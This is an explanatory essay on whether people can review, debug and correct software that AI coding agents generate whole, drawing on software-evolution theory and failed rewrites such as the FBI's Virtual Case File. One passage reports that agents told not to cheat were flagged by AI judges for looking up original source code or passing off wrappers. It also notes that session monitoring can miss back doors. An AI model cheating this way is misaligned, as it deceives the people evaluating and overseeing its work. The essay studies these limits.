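# Can people oversee software systems that AI agents generate whole?

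## What it means to oversee a generated system

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to write code, run it and revise it based on the results, working towards a goal that a person has set. A few years ago, programmers used language models mainly to write short fragments to paste into their own files. Agents now work unattended for hours, and people ask them for complete programs. Such a program can contain hundreds of thousands of lines of code and may be running before anyone has read any of it. It is an open question whether people can still find its faults, work out why it fails and change it safely. The answer depends a good deal on what "oversee" means and on what kind of job the agent had.

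### Code and how it changes

Source code is the text of a program, written in a language such as Python or C, that a computer turns into instructions and carries out. A codebase is all the source code of one system, with the history of its changes. Codebases vary widely in size. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 open-source programs to test coding agents. The median program has 8,635 lines of code and the largest has 2.7 million. At fifty lines to the page, the median program would fill about 170 printed pages and the largest about 54,000.

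Programmers rarely change a whole system at once. They save their work in commits, each a recorded set of edits with a short message about what changed. When some commits are ready, their author opens a pull request, a proposal to add those changes to the shared codebase. Colleagues can read the changed lines, comment, ask for revisions or approve. In most teams, this review is when a second person looks at the code before anyone relies on it. Merging the pull request then makes the changes part of the system.

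Programmers also keep a test suite, a set of automated checks that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what is expected. Its main everyday use is to catch regressions, which are things that worked before a change and fail after it. For example, a programmer might add discount codes to a web shop and accidentally break the sales tax calculation. The suite will catch the error if someone has written a check for the tax on a discounted order. Otherwise, the suite will pass and the shop will undercharge. Because a suite tries a finite number of inputs, it always covers less than the program's full behaviour, as Yang and colleagues point out.

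### Three abilities and their measures

Overseeing software consists of reviewing, debugging and correcting it. A team can be good at one of these and bad at another, so each needs its own measure.

Review means finding faults by inspection, usually by reading a change before it merges. The obvious measure is the share of known faults that a reviewer finds, along with the time taken and the number of false alarms. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic estimates that if its AI model Claude had reviewed every change to claude.ai, it would have found, before release, about one in three of the bugs that later caused incidents on the site. The same measure works for human reviewers, but this figure doesn't show how Claude compares with them, because the company's engineers had already missed every bug in the sample. The figure also leaves out faults that have never caused an incident, and any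 measure based on known faults will likewise miss unknown ones.

Debugging starts with a failure, which a person has to trace to its cause. It can be measured by how often the person names the true cause and how long that takes. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the company would normally expect it to take two or three days. Reproducing the crash matters because it separates a found cause from a lucky guess. But the agent did the debugging, so the case does not show that the people around it could have done the same, or could do it when the agent fails. In the same essay, one employee describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

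Correcting a system means making a requested change without breaking anything else, so a measure of correction has to check both. SWE-bench, a standard test for coding models, comes close to this. It gives a model a real open-source codebase and a real bug report, and the model must fix the bug and pass the project's own tests. Anthropic notes that models' scores rose from the low single digits to near the ceiling in two years. But the codebases in SWE-bench are established projects whose human maintainers organised the code and wrote the tests, so a high score doesn't show how well anyone, human or model, can correct a codebase that agents wrote whole.

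People may use agents as tools for overseeing a system. A developer who asks an agent for a fix and can tell whether it is right has corrected the system. If the developer can't tell, they haven't corrected it, even if the fix happens to work.

Correcting a system is easier when its code is maintainable, meaning that people can easily and safely understand it and change it later. Code can work and still be very hard to maintain. Anthropic counts code as good if it works and if another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence that Claude's code works, the company reports that staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than before. For maintainability, it relies on staff opinion, which is divided. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by the spring of 2026. Here the maker of the model is judging its own codebase,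 which is much softer evidence than a count of regressions would be.

### How much agents build between inspections

In whole-system generation, agents produce a complete system before any person inspects its parts. The alternative is development with human checkpoints, where work stops until a person has examined it and approved or changed it. Oversight depends on how much code accumulates between human inspections. The number of steps an agent takes is a poor way to tell the two approaches apart, because whole-system generation can take few steps or many. In *ProgramBench*, each agent received a working program and its documentation, without the source code or internet access, and had to write a new program that behaved the same way, with no human inspection during the work. Yang and colleagues report that GPT 5 mini averaged 15 calls to the model per program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged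 475.

That amount, which runs from a few lines to an entire codebase, is the first of two scales on which cases of agent-built software differ. Lines of code are a crude unit, since a hundred lines of settings take less thought than ten lines of encryption, but anyone can count them. The inspections also have to be real, so approving a 5,000-line pull request after reading only its title doesn't count.

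The other scale is how completely someone specified the software's behaviour beforehand. People who ask for software in ordinary language tend to leave most of that behaviour unspecified. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation*, Eibl, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2025) watched 16 students and professional developers create and edit small codebases with AI assistants. Of the 48 prompts the participants wrote, 47 named functions the program should have, but only nine mentioned how it should handle errors, and three gave an example that could serve as a test. The participants rated the results 2.8 out of 5 on average, but that rating is out of date because half of them used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. Their prompting habits are probably more durable, though 16 people is a small group to generalise from.

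A port is at the opposite end. It rewrites an existing program in another language and should keep its behaviour unchanged. The old program serves as an oracle, a trusted source of the right answer, so the port can be checked by giving both versions the same input and comparing the results. Even this kind of specification takes work to use, because someone has to think of the cases to try. The programs in *ProgramBench* contain their whole behaviour, but the agent has to run them to discover it. Yang and colleagues compare this to a developer asking a product manager what should happen in a given case.

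A thin specification hurts oversight because it leaves a reviewer with nothing to compare the code against. For example, if a shop's software refunds the postage on returned goods and nobody decided whether it should, a reviewer cannot tell whether the refund is a bug or a policy, even if they understand the code perfectly.

Three invented cases show how the scales work together.

A potter asks an agent for "an online shop for my ceramics, with card payments" and gets back 15,000 lines of code. The specification is one sentence, and the potter inspects nothing until the entire system is built. The potter can then click through the pages and place a test order, but does not know to ask what happens when two customers buy the last vase in the same second, which the agent has already settled one way or another.

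Suppose an insurer has a 200,000-line premium calculator in an ageing language, and a suite of 30,000 checks that can run against any version of it. Agents port the whole program over a weekend, and the engineers first look at the result on Monday. They face more than ten times as much unread code as the potter, but they are better off in one respect, because they can run the old program to find the right premium for any input. They may still have trouble with errors the checks miss, and when the rules for premiums change, somebody will have to find the right place to edit in code that no one on the staff wrote. A C compiler that agents built and the million-line port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, belong near this end of the two scales.

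In the last case, a developer wants to add gift cards to an existing shop. The agent proposes a 60-line change to the database and stops. The developer reads it, notices that the cards never expire, asks for an expiry date and approves the revision, and the agent moves on to the checkout page. Only a few dozen lines accumulate between inspections. The specification was thin at the start but became more detailed as the work went on, because the developer had not thought about expiry until reading the code. Checkpoints thus also help people find out what they want. This makes the effects of the two scales hard to separate in practice. A project with frequent checkpoints usually ends up with a better specification as well, so anyone comparing projects may credit the inspections with benefits that came from the specification.

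### How much code agents write

There is no single figure for the share of the world's code that agents write. The published numbers count different things.

The largest count comes from GitHub, the biggest site for hosting code. According to *Octoverse* (2026), its annual activity report, more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, or 110 million, began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that this share measures pull requests rather than lines of code, and that GitHub treats it as a minimum because it covers only the agents GitHub can detect.

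Detecting agents' work is a serious problem for all such counts. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. They found 28,154 commits from the account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the data up to October 2025. When they also searched commit messages for its signature, they found 850,157, thirty times as many. Some agents leave no mark in commits.

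Companies can count their own code more directly. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines it merged in May 2026 to Claude, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was AI-generated. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) adds that engineers still have to approve that code, and that the share across the industry has not been measured. Both companies sell the models that generate this code. A wider survey by DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, put the AI-generated share of merged code at about 30% in the first quarter of 2026. That figure comes from estimates by developers at more than 500 organisations, made before most of the rise that GitHub recorded.

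*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of faults left by agents' merged changes, borrows the phrase "agent-authored, human-reviewed" to describe the new division of labour. The "human-reviewed" part is less certain. Amplifying (2026), a little-known research site, found a human reviewer on 45.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests in prominent public repositories. The sample is small, and a recorded reviewer may have read all of the code or none of it.

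Where people do review, the work has grown. Rojas reports that about 87% of pull requests started by agents change more than one file, compared with 79% of other pull requests. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and compared early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. After firms began using agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Programmers produced code faster, but the firms' software output did not rise to match.

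This also matters for overseeing AI agents. One way to oversee an agent is to watch which commands it runs, which files it opens, and whether it follows its instructions. But the agent's code keeps running after the session ends, along with any mistake or deliberate back door in it, so watching the session would be enough only if the watchers missed nothing. In a side experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat. Nine AI judges then read the record of each attempt. For the three stronger models, a majority of judges flagged cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks, and the judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

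Most of the flagged agents had looked up the original source code. A lookup appears in the session record but may leave no trace in the finished program. The judges also checked whether agents had submitted a thin wrapper around the original program as if it were a new one. Anyone who reads and understands the code can spot a wrapper, even without the session record.

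## What theories of software evolution predict

Decades before agents wrote code, researchers tried to explain why large programs get harder to change and why the people in charge of them lose control. Most of this work assumes that people wrote the code. It can still supply predictions about systems that agents generate whole, once its claims about people are separated from its claims about code.

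### Programs that have to keep changing

While at IBM in the late 1960s, the computer scientist Meir Lehman began studying how programs change. This work led to the "laws of software evolution", which at first covered only large programs. But there was no clear line between large and small programs, so in 1980 Lehman stopped classifying them by size and divided them into three types instead, according to *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013).

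An S-type ("specified") program follows from a fixed formal specification, so people can prove it right or wrong. One example places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A P-type ("problem-solving") program approximates a solution to a problem that people can state exactly but no computer can solve exactly in a reasonable time, such as choosing the best move in chess. An E-type ("evolutionary") program is part of a human activity, such as running a shop or a payroll. The world around it keeps changing, and the program adds to the change because users who get one feature soon want another.

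Lehman's laws apply only to E-type programs. The potter's online shop is E-type from its first day. While a port is under way, the old program acts as a fixed specification, so the job is close to S-type, as are the tasks in *ProgramBench*. But once the insurer's new calculator is in service and the rules for premiums change, it becomes E-type too. An agent's success at the port is therefore weak evidence about how the years of later changes will go.

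Lehman had three laws of software evolution in 1974 and eight by 1996. Three of the eight matter most for oversight. Under the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting an E-type system or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Under the law of increasing complexity, a system grows more complex as it evolves unless people work to prevent it. The third is the law of conservation of familiarity. According to Lehman, Ramil and colleagues (1997) in *Metrics and Laws of Software Evolution*, everyone involved with a system, including its developers and users, must maintain their mastery of what it contains and how it behaves, and growth that is too fast reduces this mastery. Lehman and colleagues infer that average growth per release stays constant over a system's life.

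The familiarity law combines a claim about people with a claim about growth curves. Researchers have mostly tested the one about growth, because release sizes are easier to measure than mastery.

### Whether growth slows down

The first data came from OS/360, the operating system for IBM's mainframe computers. In *A model of large program development*, Belady and Lehman (1976) analysed 21 releases and measured size in modules, the separate units that made up the system. OS/360 grew by about 200 modules per release on average, and only three releases added more than about 400. The first of these was so poor that IBM had to follow it with an unplanned clean-up release. The other two had late schedules and disappointing performance, and with one of them the system split into at least two. This limit on growth barely changed in almost ten years, even though the programmers gained experience,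 better tools and higher-level languages.

Three bad releases of one system are weak evidence for a law. Belady and Lehman also measured complexity crudely, as the share of all modules that programmers had to handle in a release. On their fitted curve, that share rises from about 14% at the start to about two-thirds by the 21st release.

Władysław Turski, who worked with Lehman, later expressed the slowdown as a formula:

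S(i+1) = S(i) + E / S(i)²

Here S(i) is the number of modules in release i, and E is a constant that Lehman and colleagues interpret as the effort that goes into each release. The same effort adds less to a bigger system. Suppose a system starts with 100 modules and E is 1,000,000. The next release adds 1,000,000 / 100², or 100 modules, for a total of 200. The one after that adds 1,000,000 / 200², or 25, for 225, and the third adds about 20, for about 245. Doubling the system again, to 490 modules, would take roughly 34 more releases. In the long run, size grows with the cube root of effort, so eight times the effort per release gives a system only twice as big. One possible reason for the square is that the number of pairs of modules that could interfere with each other grows roughly with the square of the number of modules.

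Lehman and colleagues tried the formula on a financial transaction system from the company Logica, which grew from 977 to 2,699 modules over 21 releases. With E estimated from only the first six releases, the formula missed the actual sizes by about 75 modules on average, under 3% of the final size. But a straight line through all the data fitted about as well. They preferred the formula partly because its predictions settled after fewer releases and partly because no system can grow forever. The second reason is sensible but is not evidence about these 21 releases. They also marked their own claim of constant average growth as doubtful.

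Linux, by contrast, grew at an increasing rate. In *Evolution in Open Source Software*, Godfrey and Tu studied 96 versions of its kernel (the core of the operating system) released between 1994 and 2000. The kernel grew from 165,000 lines to more than two million, although they had expected growth to slow as it got bigger, especially since its development was loosely planned. Their fitted curve, which leaves out comments and blank lines, implies about 250 new lines a day at the start and about 1,100 a day after 2,000 days.

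The kind of code Linux was gaining may be part of the explanation. Godfrey and Tu found that almost all of the largest files were drivers for complicated hardware devices. Drivers depend little on one another, so a programmer can write one without mastering the rest of the kernel. Linux also gained contributors as it grew, and by January 2000 its credits listed more than 300 significant ones. Apparently, a system can grow beyond what any one person understands if it divides into fairly independent parts and each part has people who understand it. Agents may well generate systems with such parts, but generating a whole system does not give anyone an understanding of them.

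Linux's accelerating growth was not typical, either. Robles, Amor and colleagues (2005) studied Linux alongside a range of other free software and found that growth accelerated only in exceptional cases, though Herraiz and colleagues cite the same study as confirming the Linux result. Herraiz and colleagues also describe a study of 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, in which about 40% grew at an increasing rate, usually large projects with many contributors. Linux's growth became roughly linear after its release policy changed.

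In the studies that Herraiz and colleagues compare, the law of continuing change held every time, while the laws of increasing complexity and conservation of familiarity failed in most. These failures are weaker evidence against the two laws than they seem. Several of the studies inferred complexity from the growth curve alone, on the assumption that a complex system must slow down. One study measured the complexity of Linux's code and found that the average was falling, but this was because programmers kept adding small, simple functions, which can lower the average without making the complex parts any simpler. The complexity law is also hard to refute, because it exempts systems where someone works to keep complexity down, and nobody has defined how much work that takes. The part of the familiarity law that matters most for oversight is its claim that people lose their mastery of a system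 that grows too fast, and a growth curve can't show whether they do.

### What the makers know

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, and that the program text is secondary. Naur calls this understanding a theory, in a sense taken from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory of an activity can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is, and can see how a new demand would best fit in.

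Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. One group built it, and a second group wanted to extend it to handle a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the annotated source code and extensive design notes. But in several major cases it proposed patches that would have wrecked the design, although the existing structure already had facilities for the job and the documentation discussed them at length. The original group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the original group's guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but many shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

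That example is about correction, and Naur has another about debugging. A company that sold factory-monitoring systems, each about 200,000 lines long, had a group of programmers who installed them and diagnosed faults. These programmers had worked on the software for years, since it was being designed, and relied almost entirely on their own knowledge and the annotated code. They couldn't think of any further documentation that would help. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily. Both cases are anecdotes, without measurements of time or error rates.

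Naur argues that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it goes on running and producing useful results. He considers rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", so a new team should usually discard the program text and solve the problem afresh, at no higher cost. Fred Brooks's warning about overambitious second systems and Joel Spolsky's argument against rewriting working code both weigh against starting over. Naur expected that entirely dead programs would rarely need reviving, because some of the original team's knowledge would nearly always survive. That need could become routine when AI agents generate whole systems, because no person has ever held the theory of those programs.

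In *Software Aging*, a 1994 lecture, David Parnas, a software engineer known for his work on dividing programs into modules, distinguishes two kinds of ageing. Software can age because its owners leave it alone while users come to expect more. A program that Parnas built in 1960 would still do its job perfectly, but nobody would use it. Software can also age because people who don't understand its design keep changing it, which Parnas calls "ignorant surgery". Each such change adds an exception to the original design rules, and the next maintainer has to know both the rules and the exceptions. After enough of these changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the product.

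Parnas is more hopeful than Naur about what written records can do. His recommendations include precise documentation and designs that confine each likely change to a small amount of code. He also recommends reviews by the people responsible for maintenance long before any code exists, but whole-system generation skips those reviews.

Parnas also reports a case that challenges Naur's view. An undergraduate was documenting a program that had stopped working and whose author had left the country. The student had to go carefully through every routine, and the student's suggested changes got the program running again. Parnas doesn't give the program's size, and it may have been small. Naur could also reply that the student had built a new theory instead of recovering the author's, though a new theory may be enough for someone who needs a working program.

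Fred Brooks, who managed the development of OS/360, divided the difficulties of programming into accidental and essential ones in the 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as slow machines or awkward languages. Essential difficulties come from the task itself, because someone has to work out what the program should do in many interlocking cases and fit it to laws, customs and other systems that follow no tidy pattern. Brooks reasoned that removing all accidental work could make programmers ten times as productive only if that work made up more than nine-tenths of the total.

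This limit on speed may not apply to agents, because they do essential work too. When the potter's agent decided who gets the last vase, it made the kind of decision Brooks meant. But a reviewer still has to notice and judge each such decision in the code, without having thought through the alternatives while building the system.

### When the maker can re-read everything

Some of these arguments depend on the fact that people read slowly, forget and change jobs. An agent with enough capacity could read the entire codebase before every change, and it doesn't need to have been there from the start. So the familiarity law may matter much less for the agent. It still applies to people, who have to master the same growing system but learn no faster than before.

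Turski's formula gives a rough idea of how much re-reading could help. Suppose reading were the only work a change required, and an agent re-read the whole system for each module it added. The work per module would then grow with the size of the system rather than its square, so each release would add E / S(i) modules. If E is set to 10,000 to keep the first step the same, a system that starts with 100 modules grows to 200, 250 and 290 over three releases, instead of 200, 225 and 245. Growth still slows, but less sharply, and much of this advantage disappears if the agent also has to work out how all the parts affect one another.

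Other premises are about the code and how people use it, so they apply whether people or agents wrote it. Belady and Lehman argue that when programmers make too many changes before real users try them, faults accumulate and become entangled, which makes them much harder to fix. Tests are of limited help, because the people who design them have only a partial view of how others will use the system. A system that agents build in a weekend has had no real use when they finish it, even if they have read the code many times.

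Re-reading the code alone doesn't answer Naur's argument either, because the second compiler group could re-read the source as often as it liked. Goedecke, who blogs about software engineering, thinks Naur overstates the case for rewriting large programs. But he agrees that recovering a theory is hard, and points out that agents must build one from scratch every time they start.

The strongest reply is that much of the theory behind a program leaves traces in its text, which language models are very good at reading. *Holding A Theory*, an essay on Naur by codepoetics, argues that a theory is "not wholly intransmissible" because the program itself passes part of it on. The essay grants that a model lacks a theory of the program it is writing and so tends to extend the program in odd ways, but holds that models are almost inhumanly good at following the traces a theory has left in the code.

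This reply exposes a weakness in Naur's argument. Naur argues that a programmer has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that such resemblances, like those between faces or tunes, can't be reduced to rules. But computers have now learned to recognise faces and tunes from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. A skill that can't be put into rules may still be learnable from text, and language models have trained on a vast amount of code.

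The programming blogger ratfactor disagrees, arguing that a model learns from the output of theory-building without doing the work, so it can only appear to have a theory. This dispute matters less for correction than it seems to, because people can check most of Naur's criteria, such as whether the agent explains the program accurately and meets a new demand without damaging the program's structure. An agent that did these things reliably would be useful whether or not we said it had a theory.

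An agent can understand a system without its owners understanding it well enough to oversee it. They can ask the agent about the system, but they need a way to check its answers. A system that agents generated whole may also contain poorer traces of its design. The compiler's text recorded the design of a group that understood it, while generated code records only as much consistency as the agents maintained between sessions. If an agent left no record of why it chose one design over another, a new agent asked about the choice later can only offer a plausible guess.

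### Predictions

None of these theories includes a test for agent-built systems, but we can derive some from them. The first two predictions below are about review, the next two about debugging, and the rest about correction.

- Reviewers will find a smaller share of the faults in a system that arrives whole than in the same code delivered in small parts, even with the same total reading time. This follows from the familiarity law's claim about mastery. Equal shares would count against it.
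- The faults that reviewers miss will more often be unwanted decisions than plain errors, because essential complexity leaves them nothing to compare the code with. Ports, which have an oracle, should therefore turn out better than systems built from a short request. If a thin specification makes no difference to what reviewers miss, this is wrong.
- People who took no part in building a system will take longer to find the true cause of a failure, and will more often treat a symptom. Naur would expect much of this gap to remain even with full documentation. If an agent that reads the code for them closes the gap, the reply about traces is right, at least for debugging.
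- The more code goes into service at once, the longer each fault will take to trace, because the faults will be entangled. Frequent releases to real users should help even if nobody reads the code in between.
- As agents make one change after another to the same codebase, each change will cause more regressions and touch more files, even if every change passes its tests when it is made. Parnas and Naur both lead to this prediction. If agents that re-read the code keep the rate of regressions flat over a long series of changes, then their re-reading is making up for the missing theory.
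- Regular restructuring will slow that decline, whether people or agents do it, since the law of increasing complexity allows for such work. If agents restructure often and changes get harder at the same rate anyway, the trouble lies in something that tidier code can't fix.
- Systems whose design people examined during the work will be easier to correct later than systems generated whole, even when both started from equally detailed specifications. If the difference vanishes once the specifications match, then the checkpoints helped mainly by improving the specification.

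## What failed and successful rewrites show

Organisations have often replaced a large working system all at once. Some of these rewrites resemble whole-system generation, because developers write a great deal of code before anyone depends on it, and the people who later maintain it may not have helped write it. The cases below can show where faults came from when a system arrived whole, who noticed them and how hard they were to fix. People wrote all the code in these cases, so they aren't evidence of how good agents' code is.

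### Netscape starts again

Netscape made the most popular web browser of the mid-1990s. It released version 4 in 1997 and its next major version, numbered 6, in November 2000. In between, the company stopped extending its old code and rewrote most of the browser.

As Netscape's new browser entered public testing, Spolsky (2000), in *Things You Should Never Do, Part I*, called rewriting code from scratch the "single worst strategic mistake that any software company can make". He describes a two-page function that only displays a window but has gained extra lines that nobody can explain. Those lines are bug fixes, such as one for a computer that is short of memory and another for a user who pulls out a floppy disk halfway through. Each bug took weeks of real use to find and perhaps days to reproduce, although the fix may be a single line. A team that throws the function away loses all that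 work. Programmers still want to start over because code is harder to read than to write, so they mistake code they haven't understood for a mess.

Spolsky also argues that a company that rewrites its product can't respond to competitors for two or three years. He would instead improve the old code piece by piece, and he describes a project whose team spent several months rearranging its code without adding new bugs. Landley (2007), in *Reply to "Things You Should Never Do, Part I"*, mostly agrees, and notes that Linux kernel developers also tend to evolve old code into new code when they rewrite it.

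*Netscape Goes Bonkers* (Spolsky, 2000), written when version 6 came out, quotes an example from Lou Montulli, one of the browser's original programmers. The old browser had 5,000 lines of code for FTP, a way of transferring files. That code had taken three years of tuning to work with 60 types of FTP server. After Montulli left, a former colleague who was rewriting it had to come back to him with questions. This is roughly what Naur would have expected, because some of the program theory had left with Montulli.

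Other faults surfaced when the public used the browser. Netscape had rebuilt every button and text box instead of using the ones that Windows supplied, and so lost their built-in features. Right-clicking in a text box no longer opened a menu. The browser also ignored the fonts and colours that users had set in Windows, which was a serious problem for people with poor sight.

The number of bugs does not prove Spolsky's claim that rewriting makes code worse, because he also complains in the same post that Netscape hardly tested the release, and badly tested old code has bugs too. The rewrite also did not take up all the time between versions, since Netscape spent part of it on a version 5 based on the old code and dropped that version in late 1998. Microsoft was giving away its own browser with Windows, so Netscape would probably have lost users even without the rewrite. The main accounts come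 from a critic and from an engineer who says the decision to rewrite was a major reason for resigning.

The new code also fared better than Spolsky's argument suggests. Netscape had made it open source, and in 2004 the Mozilla Foundation released Firefox, a slimmer browser based on it. By the end of the decade, roughly a quarter of web users had Firefox. The rewrite was disastrous for Netscape's sales, but developers could correct and extend the result for many years. It helped that people who knew the code kept working on it while others joined.

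### The Virtual Case File

The failed rewrite at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is much better documented. In 2001 the FBI hired the contractor SAIC to modernise Automated Case Support, an electronic filing system from 1995 that still needed signed paper copies. The plan soon became a complete replacement, the Virtual Case File. According to Newswise (2005), SAIC delivered 700,000 lines of code, and the FBI scrapped the project in April 2005.

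The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of the Trilogy Information Technology Modernization* (2005) puts the commitment at $170 million over more than three years, nearly $51 million above the first estimate. FBI Director Robert Mueller told senators in February 2005 that the bureau could not recover about $105 million of this, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-76*.

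The requirements kept changing during the build. After the attacks of September 2001, the FBI decided that adapting the old system would not be enough, and its staff and the contractors spent the first half of 2002 working out what a new one should do. One project manager told the auditors that the scope of Trilogy, the wider modernisation programme, had grown by about 80%. The contracts set no firm milestones and no points at which the FBI had to review the work before it continued. The programme also went through 15 key managers in just over three years. In Internet News' *FBI's Virtual Case File Flops*, SAIC also blamed growing scope and constant turnover of managers.

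Outsiders examined the FBI's Virtual Case File several times, and their conclusions depended heavily on what they could look at. In late 2003, a committee of experts attended briefings and saw a prepared demonstration of a mock-up. In the National Research Council's *A Review of the FBI's Trilogy Information Technology Modernization Program* (2004), the committee called the system a significant step forward, but stressed that it had not seen the working application. Its warnings were mostly about the plan. The FBI had built no prototype for users to try, and had set aside less than 10% of the schedule for testing, where experienced developers would expect 35% to 50%. The FBI then intended to switch the whole bureau to the new system at once, which it called a "flash cutover". The committee urged it not to do this without a tested way of going back.

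SAIC delivered the first version in December 2003. FBI staff found 17 problems with its functions and basic design, and the bureau refused to accept it. In January 2004, a group of engineers found 37 basic design flaws. For example, a server's backup sat directly below it, so a spilled drink could destroy both. SAIC had corrected the 17 problems by March, but the system still wasn't usable.

The first thorough reading of the code seems to have come later still. From August to December 2004, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the government on engineering, studied the design documents and reviewed about 900 modules by hand. Pulliam (2005) reported the findings to the Senate in *Testimony of Mr. Gary P. Pulliam*. The design document left out 57 of 111 database modules that handled the flow of documents. Some of the code was incomplete, and some had no known purpose. Programmers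 had also written bare numbers into the database code where they should have used names. A line might check whether a case's status equals 7, with nothing to show what 7 stands for. Pulliam described this code as "nearly impossible to maintain by anyone other than the programmer who developed it".

Aerospace's review comes close to a direct test of whether outsiders can review and correct a system that arrives whole. With five months and a specialist team, they could review it at least well enough to judge its condition, though there is no way to tell what share of the faults they found. Aerospace concluded that nobody could maintain the code with its existing documentation. Reconstructing the missing documents and testing the system properly would cost a quarter to a half as much as the original development. Aerospace advised the FBI to scrap the system.

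Pulliam acknowledges that the review team had almost no contact with SAIC and counted an ambiguous document as a weakness even when a short conversation might have cleared it up. Such a review makes a system look worse than it is. But a maintainer who inherits code from a contractor, or from agents whose sessions have ended, would have much the same difficulty getting ambiguous documents explained.

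It is less clear what happened to the faults that the FBI found itself. At the hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy said that by May 2004 the bureau had identified nearly 400 potential problems and had heard that correcting them would take another year and $56 million. But according to The New York Sun's *FBI Knew Flaws Of VCF Software But Pushed On*, congressional investigators found that the bureau never told the contractor about them. It is hard to see how anyone could have priced the repairs without that list.

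Mueller also told the senators that the project had needed a software engineer who could closely examine what SAIC was writing, and that the FBI had not provided one. Pulliam adds that SAIC held reviews of requirements and progress, but no system-level design reviews. The FBI therefore went two and a half years without a good view of the system itself.

### Sentinel finishes the job

The FBI started again in March 2006 with Sentinel. The contractor Lockheed Martin was to build it in four phases, and the FBI expected the whole project to cost $425 million and finish by December 2009. Sentinel went into service in July 2012, after the bureau had taken over development and begun working in two-week steps. The project's full history is weaker evidence for frequent checkpoints than this outline suggests.

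Lockheed Martin had already tried building Sentinel in smaller pieces. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel Project* (2011) describes how, after the first phase, the FBI and the company divided the remaining work into increments, intending to give users something new every three to six months. But the next phase was late, and employees who tried part of it in 2009 gave it overwhelmingly negative reviews. The Washington Times (2010) reported that Sentinel could process only four of the 18 forms expected by July 2010, after $405 million of spending. That month the FBI told Lockheed Martin to stop. An independent assessment had projected that finishing the project would take another six years and $351 million.

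The FBI planned to finish the project in one year for $32.6 million. It took direct charge, cut Lockheed Martin's staff on the project from about 135 to about 10, and divided the work into two-week "sprints", each meant to end with working functions. By late August 2011, the team had used 22 of its 24 sprints and completed half of the planned work. It finished the rest in 2012, later than the new plan but years earlier than the projection.

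When the FBI moved to smaller steps, its own staff also took over development, the team became much smaller, and it could reuse technology from the earlier phases. Any of these changes could have rescued the project without the sprints. The cost comparison also makes the project look cheaper than it was. In the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Interim Report on the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Implementation of the Sentinel* (2012), auditors note that the official total of $441 million left out about $60 million for two years of operation, which the earlier budget had included, and about $30 million for the FBI's own employees.

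Some of the checkpoints were also weak. The auditors found that staff had marked functions as complete before finishing the required tests, and they found no records showing that any accepted function met the project's own criteria. Independent reviewers complained that the FBI wasn't letting them see design documents in time. The bureau's chief technology officer replied that the reviewers had what they needed, and that wider access might slow the developers during each sprint.

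A full rehearsal probably did more good. In October 2011, 743 employees used Sentinel as their case management system, and it went down twice. The FBI concluded that the hardware was too weak, postponed the launch and bought $6.2 million of new equipment. Months of sprints had not exposed this problem, because it appeared only when many people used the system together. The team had built Sentinel in small steps but delivered it to the whole bureau in a single release.

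Replacing the old system was harder than building a new one. Automated Case Support had to keep running after Sentinel launched, partly because its code was so intertwined with a separate name-checking program that the name checks would have failed without it. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Status of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Sentinel Program* (2014) includes a survey of 2,513 employees, of whom 1,150 responded. Most respondents thought Sentinel had improved the FBI's work. But only 42% of those who used its search function said they often got the results they needed, and 20 people volunteered that the old system's search was better. The FBI had released four significant updates by then, so its developers could change the new system, but the auditors had not measured whether the latest search fixes helped.

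### One weekend at TSB

The British bank TSB had no comparable rehearsal at full scale. It had separated from Lloyds Bank but still rented Lloyds's computer systems, and its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move TSB to a platform of its own. Sabadell's technology company, Sabis, adapted the group's existing banking software for British use, so the project was more a replacement than a rewrite from scratch. Over a weekend in April 2018, TSB moved most of its operations and the records of about 5.2 million customers to the new platform.

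The records transferred safely, but the platform began to fail as soon as customers used it. Up to 1.9 million people could not get into their accounts, and branches and telephone lines also had trouble. TSB did not return to normal until December 2018, and the failure cost it about £330 million that year. In 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's two main banking regulators, fined it £48.65 million in total.

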